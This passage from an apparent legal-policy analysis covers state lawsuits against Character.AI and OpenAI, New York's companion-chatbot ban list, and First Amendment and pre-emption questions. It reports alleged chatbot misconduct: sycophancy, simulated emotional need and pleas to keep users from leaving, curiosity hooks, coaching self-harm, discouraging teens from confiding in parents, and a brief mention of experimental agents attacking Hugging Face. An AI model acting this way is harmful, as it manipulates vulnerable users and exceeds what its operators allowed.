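The state also alleges that the technology "induces users into divulging their most private thoughts and emotions", according to FKKS's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot* explains that the state supports this with a claim that the company exploited children's data, brought under a privacy law that took effect eight days before the state announced the lawsuit. Kentucky wants penalties of at least $2,000 per violation, LegalReader reported. Character.AI responded that it had gone further than the law required by removing open-ended chat for minors.

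The company's bankruptcy makes the case less useful as a test. A bankruptcy filing generally doesn't stop a state from enforcing its consumer law, but the state would have to collect any penalty through the bankruptcy process along with other creditors. A new owner also might not keep the ban on minors. Forty attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the company's restrictions on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reported that, by late November, 42 attorneys general were trying to block the sale of users' chats.

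Other companion operators have faced complaints and investigations. In January 2025, advocacy groups including the Young People's Alliance asked the FTC to investigate Replika over its advertising and over design choices they said encouraged emotional dependence. That August, Texas's attorney general began investigating whether Meta and Character.AI had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health tools.

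### Eight states against OpenAI

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on October 14, 2026. People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. They also allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and has coached people to kill themselves or others. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Arizona also alleges ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents or friends what they have shared with it.

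The suits against OpenAI rely mainly on general consumer statutes such as Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act, although Nebraska also cites its newer law on online design for children (Carolino, 2026, *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*). They mainly argue that OpenAI released a dangerous product and lied about its safety. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a Platformer newsletter article, traces this approach to New Mexico's case against Meta. A jury there imposed $375 million in penalties because Meta had told the public that its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they were not. A judge later ordered a further $567 million in relief.

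Under this theory, a state can avoid the hardest questions about companions, such as whether "please don't leave" misled anyone, by showing that the company's advertising was misleading. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, points to advertisements that promised parents "always-on teen safety protections", according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

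The drawback of deception claims is that an operator can answer them by changing its advertising. An app that openly told adults "your companion will ask you to stay" would deceive few of them, and the companion could keep asking. The states have also asked for changes to ChatGPT itself and for limits on OpenAI's development of self-improving models, but a court that finds only false advertising may be reluctant to order a redesign of the product.

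The cases are at an early stage, and no court seems to have ruled on the claims. OpenAI points to its parental controls and break reminders, and in August it launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Fortune notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate that launch, although Common Sense Media says some of the new protections don't work as intended. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI*, the company will probably also argue that the people harmed were already in crisis.

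More states may follow. On June 12, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a 42-state coalition, Harvey (2026) reported in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The investigation covers user engagement and the impact on older people as well as children, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. So it is more likely than the eight suits to examine what keeps people talking.

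### "Credulous and unthinking minors"

New York's new law on companions revives an older, stricter definition of deception. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026, S9051B), output is "deceptive as to minors" if it has the "capacity or tendency to deceive" them, including "credulous and unthinking minors".

The wording goes back to a 1910 case in which a federal appeals court in New York considered whether shoppers might confuse two brands of toothbrush, Keepclean and Sta-Kleen. The court wrote that the law protects the public, including "the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous", rather than experts. The same court applied the idea to FTC cases in 1944, when it upheld an order against the makers of a face cream called Rejuvenescence. In 1977 New York's highest court adopted the phrase for a city consumer law.

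Regulators and courts later moved towards asking whether a practice would mislead a reasonable consumer. The FTC adopted this test in its 1983 policy, partly because almost any advertisement will mislead somebody, and New York's highest court adopted it for the state's main consumer statute in 1995. Courts still apply the older standard under New York's civil fraud statute, asking whether a practice has a "capacity or tendency to deceive".

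The choice of standard could decide a case about a companion that pleads with a child to stay. Suppose a 14-year-old knows that her companion is an AI, and it tells her it will be sad if she leaves. Under the FTC's test, the operator can argue that a reasonable 14-year-old would not believe it. Under item (g) of New York's list, which bans deceiving minors about whether the companion has feelings, the attorney general needs to show only that the message could mislead a credulous child. New York's standard makes sense for a product that talks to children with no adult nearby to correct a false impression. But it also means that even thoughtful 17-year-olds get a chatbot designed for the most trusting child.

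The standard offers less protection against curiosity hooks. Item (g) covers only deception about the companion's nature, and a hook such as "one more thing" contains no such deception.

### How the two approaches compare

The table compares the general laws of Europe and the United States with the two strongest American lists, using the House version of Washington's bill.

| | EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | FTC Act and state consumer laws | New York and Washington bans |
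|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | All consumers, with extra protection for vulnerable groups | All consumers, judged by a reasonable member of any targeted group | Minors, plus New York users whose age the operator has not checked |
| What the authority must prove | Usually that the practice is misleading or aggressive and likely to change a decision | That it is likely to mislead, or causes a substantial and unavoidable injury | A banned feature (New York) or a lack of reasonable measures (Washington) |
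| Purchase or injury | No injury, but a "transactional decision" | No purchase federally, though some states need a transaction; injury for unfairness | Neither |
| Intent | Not required | Not required federally; affects penalties in many states | Not required in New York; may matter for some of Washington's techniques |
| Speed | Slow, case by case | Slow, often years | Slow to pass, then quicker to apply |
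| Clarity for operators | Low outside the blacklist | Low | Higher, with disputes at the edges |
| New tactics | Covered if they meet a general test | Covered if they meet a general test | Often missed until someone extends the list |
| Adults | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |
| Remedies | Orders and fines, including at least 4% of turnover as the maximum in some cross-border cases | FTC orders, with limited fines for first violations; state penalties and orders | Up to $25,000 per violation in New York; state and private suits in Washington |

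The most important difference is what the authority has to prove. General law requires evidence about how people react, whereas a screenshot may be enough under New York's list. The list therefore saves time and money, but an operator can break the law with a message that affected nobody.

State law can add another obstacle to cases against free apps. Kansas's consumer statute applies to sales and other supplies "for value", so OpenAI could argue that it doesn't cover people who use ChatGPT free. The state could reply that the data those users provide counts as value. The statute also bans unconscionable practices and directs courts to consider whether a business took advantage of people who could not protect their own interests. This test is closer to Europe's idea of undue influence than the FTC's tests are, and may be better suited to a companion's plea.

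General law is also slow. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, and the jury gave its verdict more than two years later. New York's companion law took nine months from introduction to signature, though the first disputes over what its twelve items mean could also take years to resolve.

A lawsuit also binds only the company that loses or settles. Fortune reported that Meta agreed to new child-safety measures in an August 2026 settlement worth up to $18 billion, then urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI responded to the eight states by calling for policies that "apply to the entire AI industry". Defendants have an obvious interest in saying this, but a rule that covers one chatbot out of hundreds does leave users free to move to a worse one.

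### The argument that existing law is enough

*Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, published by EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, states that "No law has an AI exemption." State attorneys general have acted on that view. According to Carolino, Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, argued that states could move quickly while Congress deliberated. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* notes that other states can adapt Kentucky's legal theories to their own statutes.

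General law can also cover conduct that its drafters did not foresee. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. In response, California sued under its long-standing unfair competition law, through the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Legislators wrote that law without AI agents in mind and did not need to amend it first. The same flexibility could help against new kinds of manipulative farewell.

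A third advantage is that general tests take context into account. An AI tutor that says "I think you did a great job" doesn't injure or deceive anyone, so its operator is unlikely to be liable under consumer law, but New York's list may forbid the sentence. Ambrose counts restricting content and blaming sycophancy among the mistakes legislators should avoid, and warns that nearly 100 state chatbot bills could produce a confusing patchwork. General law can also produce a patchwork, since courts in eight states may now reach different conclusions about ChatGPT.

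### The argument for named bans

Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026) warn that existing law does not squarely cover this technology. That seems right for emotional pressure. The states' suits lead with suicide, violence and false claims of safety, and treat simulated compassion mainly as the way OpenAI won users' trust. A teenager whose companion makes them feel guilty every night, but who suffers no measurable harm, would have a weak case under any of these statutes.

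Specific bans also remain in force if a company abandons its voluntary safeguards. If a buyer of Character.AI let minors back in, states relying on general law would have to prove their case again, while New York's list of bans would bind the new owner immediately. Specific bans also help operators, because engineers can test whether a chatbot "claims to have human emotions" more easily than whether it causes "substantial injury".

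The next table tries both arguments on the same two messages, sent as a user says goodnight in a free app.

| Message and user | FTC Act | EU Directive | New York and Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plea of need, 15-year-old | Arguable deception | Arguable as undue influence | Banned in New York, covered in Washington |
| Plea of need, lonely adult | Weak | Arguable as undue influence | Not covered once the operator knows the user is an adult |
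| Curiosity hook, 15-year-old | Weak | Arguable if continued use counts as a transaction | Probably allowed in New York, unclear in Washington |
| Curiosity hook, lonely adult | Weak | Arguable if continued use counts as a transaction | Not covered once the operator knows the user is an adult |

Specific bans clearly do better than general law in one case in the table, the plea to a child. That case worries legislators most, and general law would take years to settle it. But the argument for existing law holds for adults, who would have no protection without it, though that protection is thin in the United States. Neither approach deals well with the hook.

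### A general duty with an updatable list

Legislators could combine the two approaches in one law that gives operators a general duty towards every user and lists practices that are always unlawful. A regulator could add to the list as tactics change.

For companions, the general duty might forbid using a user's attachment or withholding information to obstruct a decision to leave, cut down or stop paying. A breach would not require a purchase or an injury, which would remove the main weaknesses of European and American law. The authority would still have to show that the practice was likely to delay or change the decision. The list of banned practices could begin with the clearest cases, such as threats of self-harm when a user leaves, pleas to minors and requests for money to continue a relationship. Adults who wanted a possessive character could opt in to some of these practices, but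 not to threats.

Parts of this design already exist. British ministers can amend the UK's blacklist by regulation if Parliament approves, although only the EU's legislators can change the Directive's. New York's attorney general can also extend the state's list, though probably not to every curiosity hook.

The FTC could in theory write a national list of banned practices, because its rules can define unfair or deceptive practices and companies that break them can be fined. But the process is slow, and courts can strike down the resulting rules. The agency spent years on a rule to make subscriptions as easy to cancel as to start, and a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the FTC had skipped a required economic analysis. A regulator with specific authority over AI companions would need a simpler procedure.

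Suppose such a regulator ran goodbye tests on the most popular apps and found that hooks had become common after the law banned pleas. It could publish the results and propose a new item for the list, which might require companions to accept a goodbye without trying to delay the user. Operators could have a few months to comment and change their models. Until the new item took effect, the regulator could use the general duty against the worst cases, but would have to prove the effect on users. If a company had relied on the list in good faith, the regulator could first order it to stop, and fine it only if it continued.

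The main objection is that this gives a regulator a lot of power over what chatbots may say. An official who can add to a blacklist could ban a practice in response to a single shocking news story, or ban things that many users like. The danger is greater when the same elected attorney general writes the rules and brings the cases, as in New York. Legislators could limit the power by requiring published evidence that a practice obstructs users' decisions, applying new items only to future conduct and making each item lapse after five years unless the regulator renews it. These steps would delay new bans, but a hook that takes up a minute or two of users' time is not an emergency. Legislators already know enough to ban more urgent dangers by name, such as a companion that threatens to kill itself.

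## Free speech and federal limits on American rules

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how far a state can ban a companion app from saying "I'll be lonely without you", because such a ban regulates words, whereas a ban on hidden charges regulates what a business does. Applying general consumer law raises the same problem, because a court order to stop a companion from pleading restricts the same words.

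### How courts test limits on speech

A law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its subject or message. A rough test is whether an official has to read the message to know if it broke the law. Most content-based laws face strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Intermediate scrutiny is more lenient and applies to laws that limit speech regardless of what it says, such as a noise limit. The government needs an important interest, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than that interest requires.

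Commercial speech mainly means speech that proposes a sale. Courts apply a version of intermediate scrutiny to limits on it, and a state can ban it if it is misleading. "Subscribe tonight or you'll lose me" probably counts as commercial speech. "Please don't leave" in a free app offers nothing for sale, so an operator can argue that it deserves full protection. False advertising claims, like those in the states' suits against OpenAI, are much less vulnerable to a free speech challenge than a claim about the plea itself.

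Children also have free speech rights. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court gave the state's studies little weight, partly because they showed correlation and not cause. Most research on heavy companion use also shows only correlation, and the farewell experiments measured only a short delay in leaving among adults.

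### Whether a companion's reply is speech

These tests matter only if a companion's replies count as speech. Lyons (2026) argues in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that many chatbot outputs do. He adds in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (2026) that courts should consider a rule's purpose and its likely effect on speech. On this view a state can still punish some harmful replies, but it has to justify the restriction.

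A second argument relies on the user's right to receive information. The digital rights group EFF argues that this right exists even where the speaker has no right to speak, and that chatbot replies also reflect what users asked for. The argument therefore doesn't depend on who the speaker is. It works well for an adult who has chosen a possessive character, but less well for someone who has just said goodnight and wants the conversation to end.

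Opponents of First Amendment protection for chatbot output argue that nobody is speaking. In the suit over Sewell Setzer's death, his mother, Megan Garcia, argued that output is not speech unless it reflects a human intention to communicate, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. Her lawyers cited a 1983 appeals court decision that a talking cat called Blackie had no free speech rights. The comparison is weak because the defendant was a company, and companies do have such rights.

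A related position treats a companion as a product whose maker can be liable for a dangerous design. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, objects that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it expresses. This is a good objection when the alleged defect is a companion's pleas, which work only because of what the words mean, but it goes too far for a missing age check or a hidden exit button, which are defects whatever the characters say.

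An operator's best argument for free-speech protection is that it chose the companion's manner, much as a novelist chooses a character's lines. But that argument makes it hard to claim that the companion's pleading was an accident, and it may help a state prove that a statement was "designed" to discourage breaks.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

On May 21, 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) ruled on a request by Character.AI and the other defendants to dismiss Garcia's claims. They had made the request before anyone had gathered evidence, so the court had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true.

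The court first held that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive speech, comparing it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to defend the rights of young male customers. The company then had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. It compared its characters to those in video games but did not explain what made them similar. The court wrote that it was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech, and its heading added "at this stage".

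The judge declined to decide the question early and did not rule that chatbot output is unprotected. Goldman called the judge plainly wrong to doubt that strings of words are speech, and expected the company to raise the point again.

The court also allowed product liability claims to proceed if they arose from defects in the app and not from "ideas or expressions within the app". The complaints it treated as being about design included the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, such as stuttering. States could cite the ruling on mannerisms to argue that simulated need is a design feature too, but the court didn't explain why a mannerism such as a nervous "Uhm" is design and not expression.

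The judge declined to send the speech question to an appeals court, according to EFF, and the January 2026 settlement ended the case. As a result, *The Listener's First Amendment* notes, no appeals court has reviewed the ruling. It also contrasts the ruling with *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia court applied ordinary defamation law to ChatGPT's output, as if a publisher had written it.

No later decision seems to have settled the matter. In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* found that the courts had given no definitive guidance. The question has come up again in a federal suit by the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University. She says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and has told the court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting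 Suit*.

### What the addictive-feed cases add

The best recent precedents for states come from social media. California's SB 976 requires platforms to get a parent's consent before giving minors "addictive feeds", which select posts using information about the user. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to block that requirement (EPIC, *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation*, 2025). NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and YouTube, had challenged the provision as a whole, so it had to show that the unconstitutional uses substantially outweighed the constitutional ones. The court found that it had not.

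Meta, TikTok and Google then brought separate challenges based on how their own feeds work. On August 5, 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California denied them preliminary injunctions (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Judge Edward Davila held that the companies had not shown that their feeds were expressive. He reasoned that their software predicts what will keep a user engaged, so a feed is "merely a mirror" of the user's own perceived interests, even though employees chose engagement as the goal.

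In the judge's example, reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, a platform shows someone cat videos because software predicts they will watch them, not because its directors think cats are good. By contrast, a decision to remove posts about self-harm expresses a value.

A state could make the same argument about companions. If a model learned to plead because users tended to write back, the plea also came from a prediction about engagement. But a feed arranges posts that other people wrote, whereas a companion produces new sentences with their own meaning, such as "I exist solely for you". The feed rulings therefore help states defend rules about training targets or notifications more than rules about wording.

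In 2024 Judge Davila blocked the default limits on night-time access and notifications in SB 976, California's social media law. Operators could cite that decision to challenge the notification rule in the state's SB 1119. California could respond that social media alerts often carry news of other people's posts, while a companion's "where are you?" is only the operator's own request that the user come back.

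The feed rulings could also still change. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, calls the August decision a blow to platforms' rights and minors' ability to find lawful content they enjoy. Later that month, Davila refused to suspend the law during the companies' appeal because they had not shown that complying would cause irreparable harm (MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026)). In September, the companies urged the appeals court to block the law, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026). The court does not seem to have ruled on that request.

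Other courts have sided with companies in disputes over engagement. Goldman cites *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which an Illinois court rejected claims that the game Roblox had addicted players, reasoning that "First Amendment protections do not disappear simply because expression is impactful". An AI companion's operator would make the same argument about the companion's emotional effect on users.

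### Age checks after *Paxton*

In June 2025, the Supreme Court voted 6–3 in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* to uphold a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that minors have no right to such material, so a state may require proof of age to keep it from them. Adults do have a right to see it, but the majority treated the age check as an incidental burden on that right and therefore applied intermediate scrutiny.

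Before that decision, Goldman had written that the First Amendment ruled out mandatory age checks online "until we hear otherwise". The Court has now allowed them, but only for sexual material, and it reasoned from the state's power to deny children speech that is obscene for them. A companion that is sad, jealous or funny is not obscene for a 15-year-old, and under *Brown* a state cannot create a new category of forbidden speech merely because it thinks the speech is bad for children. A court could therefore well apply strict scrutiny to an age check for companions.

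*Paxton* should therefore help a state defend age checks for erotic role-play. It gives less support to New York's rule, which stops companions from expressing emotions or opinions to any adult whose age the operator has not checked, and to the GUARD Act, a federal bill that would bar those adults from using companions at all. The Business Council objected that New York's bill restricted adults as well as children and raised serious constitutional concerns. New York could answer that unchecked adults can still use a plain chatbot, so they lose less than they would if they were locked out completely.

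Other cases may soon show how broadly *Paxton* applies. In February 2026, an industry group sued over a Utah law that makes app stores verify users' ages whatever an app contains, according to Bloomberg Law's *Utah's App Store Age Gate Law Hit With First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026).

### Three rules under these tests

The table assumes that a court treats a companion's replies as speech. If it does not, all three rules become much easier to defend.

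| Rule | Does it depend on what the companion says? | Likely test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulated distress when a known minor says goodbye | Yes | Strict scrutiny | Little evidence of harm to minors |
| No flattery for known minors | Yes, and it disfavours praise in particular | Strict scrutiny | Covers harmless speech and is vague |
| Age check before any adult may use a companion with a personality | Yes, because a personality triggers the check | Unsettled, possibly strict scrutiny | Burdens adults' access to lawful speech |

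The ban on simulated distress at goodbye looks safest from a free-speech challenge. It applies to one kind of message at one moment, leaves the companion free to be warm at other times, and doesn't affect adults. The state can also cite the farewell experiments as evidence. An operator would reply that a 26-second delay is not a compelling problem, and that parental controls would restrict less speech. The state has a reasonable answer to the second objection, since many parents don't know which companions their children use. Evidence about repeated pleas and teenagers' sleep would strengthen its answer to the first.

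A rule that protects a user's ability to end a chat, without naming an emotion, might be even safer under the First Amendment, though a court would have to read the companion's reply to apply it. The most cautious version would require the app to close the chat without replying, which would be abrupt but would not depend on anything the companion said.

The flattery ban is the hardest of the three to defend as a restriction on content. It would let a chatbot tell a pupil that an essay is bad but perhaps not that it is good, and courts are especially hostile to laws that favour one side of a question. It could also be challenged as too vague, because a law must give people fair notice of what it forbids. Washington's narrower ban on excessive praise would be easier to defend.

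The age check imposes the largest burden because it affects every adult who wants a companion with a personality, including those who would never encounter a manipulative farewell. It would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it covered only sexual features.

The Supreme Court seems wary of attempts to recast words as conduct. *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) concerned Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, as applied to a counsellor who only talks to clients. In a suit against Minnesota's social media warning labels, NetChoice (2026) quotes the Court's statement that no official may "command our tongues or silence our voices". Although *Chiles* involved a human counsellor rather than an AI companion, operators are likely to cite it if a state classifies a companion's plea as conduct.

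Notices raise a separate problem, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts usually accept requirements to disclose plain, undisputed facts, so "You are talking to an AI" should be fairly safe. A warning that companions damage mental health would be riskier. NetChoice notes that a court has already blocked Colorado's requirement to show warning labels to minors who use social media. The state's appeal was pending when NetChoice made its complaint.

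### Challenges filed so far

No one appears to have filed a First Amendment challenge to any state's AI companion law, including New York's and California's. A challenge could come soon, since New York's list of banned features takes effect on January 1. NetChoice is already suing New York over two social media laws. One requires warning labels about addictive features (Mion, 2026, *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label*). The other is the SAFE for Kids Act, whose rules on personalised feeds and overnight alerts take effect on January 25 (*NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules*, 2026).

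NetChoice has a good record in such cases. In one of its lawsuits, described by News From The States, it lists six states where courts have paused laws on social media use, including Ohio, Georgia and Arkansas. But it can also lose when it challenges a provision as a whole, as it did in the SB 976 litigation. New York's twelve items range from sexual content to flattery, so a challenger would do better to challenge the weakest ones than to ask a court to strike down the whole list.

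Operators have reasons not to sue first. OpenAI supported SB 1119, and companies are unlikely to want to open a case by defending a chatbot that makes children feel guilty. They may prefer to wait until an attorney general sues them and then raise the First Amendment as a defence. Private lawsuits could also shape what companions say, even without a statute. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* argues that such suits may restrict chatbots more than legislation does, because developers who fear broad liability will limit what their models can say.

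### The executive order on state AI laws

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law. Only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it, can pre-empt a state law, so a president can't cancel one by order. President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, that aims to replace differing state AI laws with a national framework by putting indirect pressure on states. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them.

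The order's exception for child safety is narrower than its supporters sometimes suggest. The order told officials to draft a law for Congress that would pre-empt conflicting state AI laws but exempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety. That exemption applies only to the proposal to Congress, and does not expressly stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one. Challenging limits on chatbots that plead with children to stay would be politically awkward, which may protect New York more than the order's text does. Rules that also cover adults, such as those in the Illinois bill, have less protection, both politically and under the text.

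The order singles out state laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs". A ban on simulated distress would be hard to challenge on that ground, because a companion's claim that it will be lonely tonight is false. Mandatory audits and published safety summaries may be easier to challenge, since the order also targets disclosure requirements that would violate the First Amendment.

### Bills in Congress

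Congress has not passed a general pre-emption law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Levy reported in October 2026 that Congress was doing little to regulate AI and that the president was still warning states not to regulate it.

The main chatbot bills would add federal rules rather than simply preempt state ones. The GUARD Act would keep state laws that protect users at least as well as it does. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Durbin and Hawley, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. The bill would settle whether a chatbot is a product, but would leave open whether its words are speech under the First Amendment, which Congress cannot override by statute.

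The wording of the pre-emption clause in any future federal bill may matter more than the bill's safety rules. If the clause overrode only conflicting state laws, most of New York's list could remain in force. A clause overriding every state law "relating to" children's use of chatbots could displace the whole list, even if the federal law required only a reminder every three hours.
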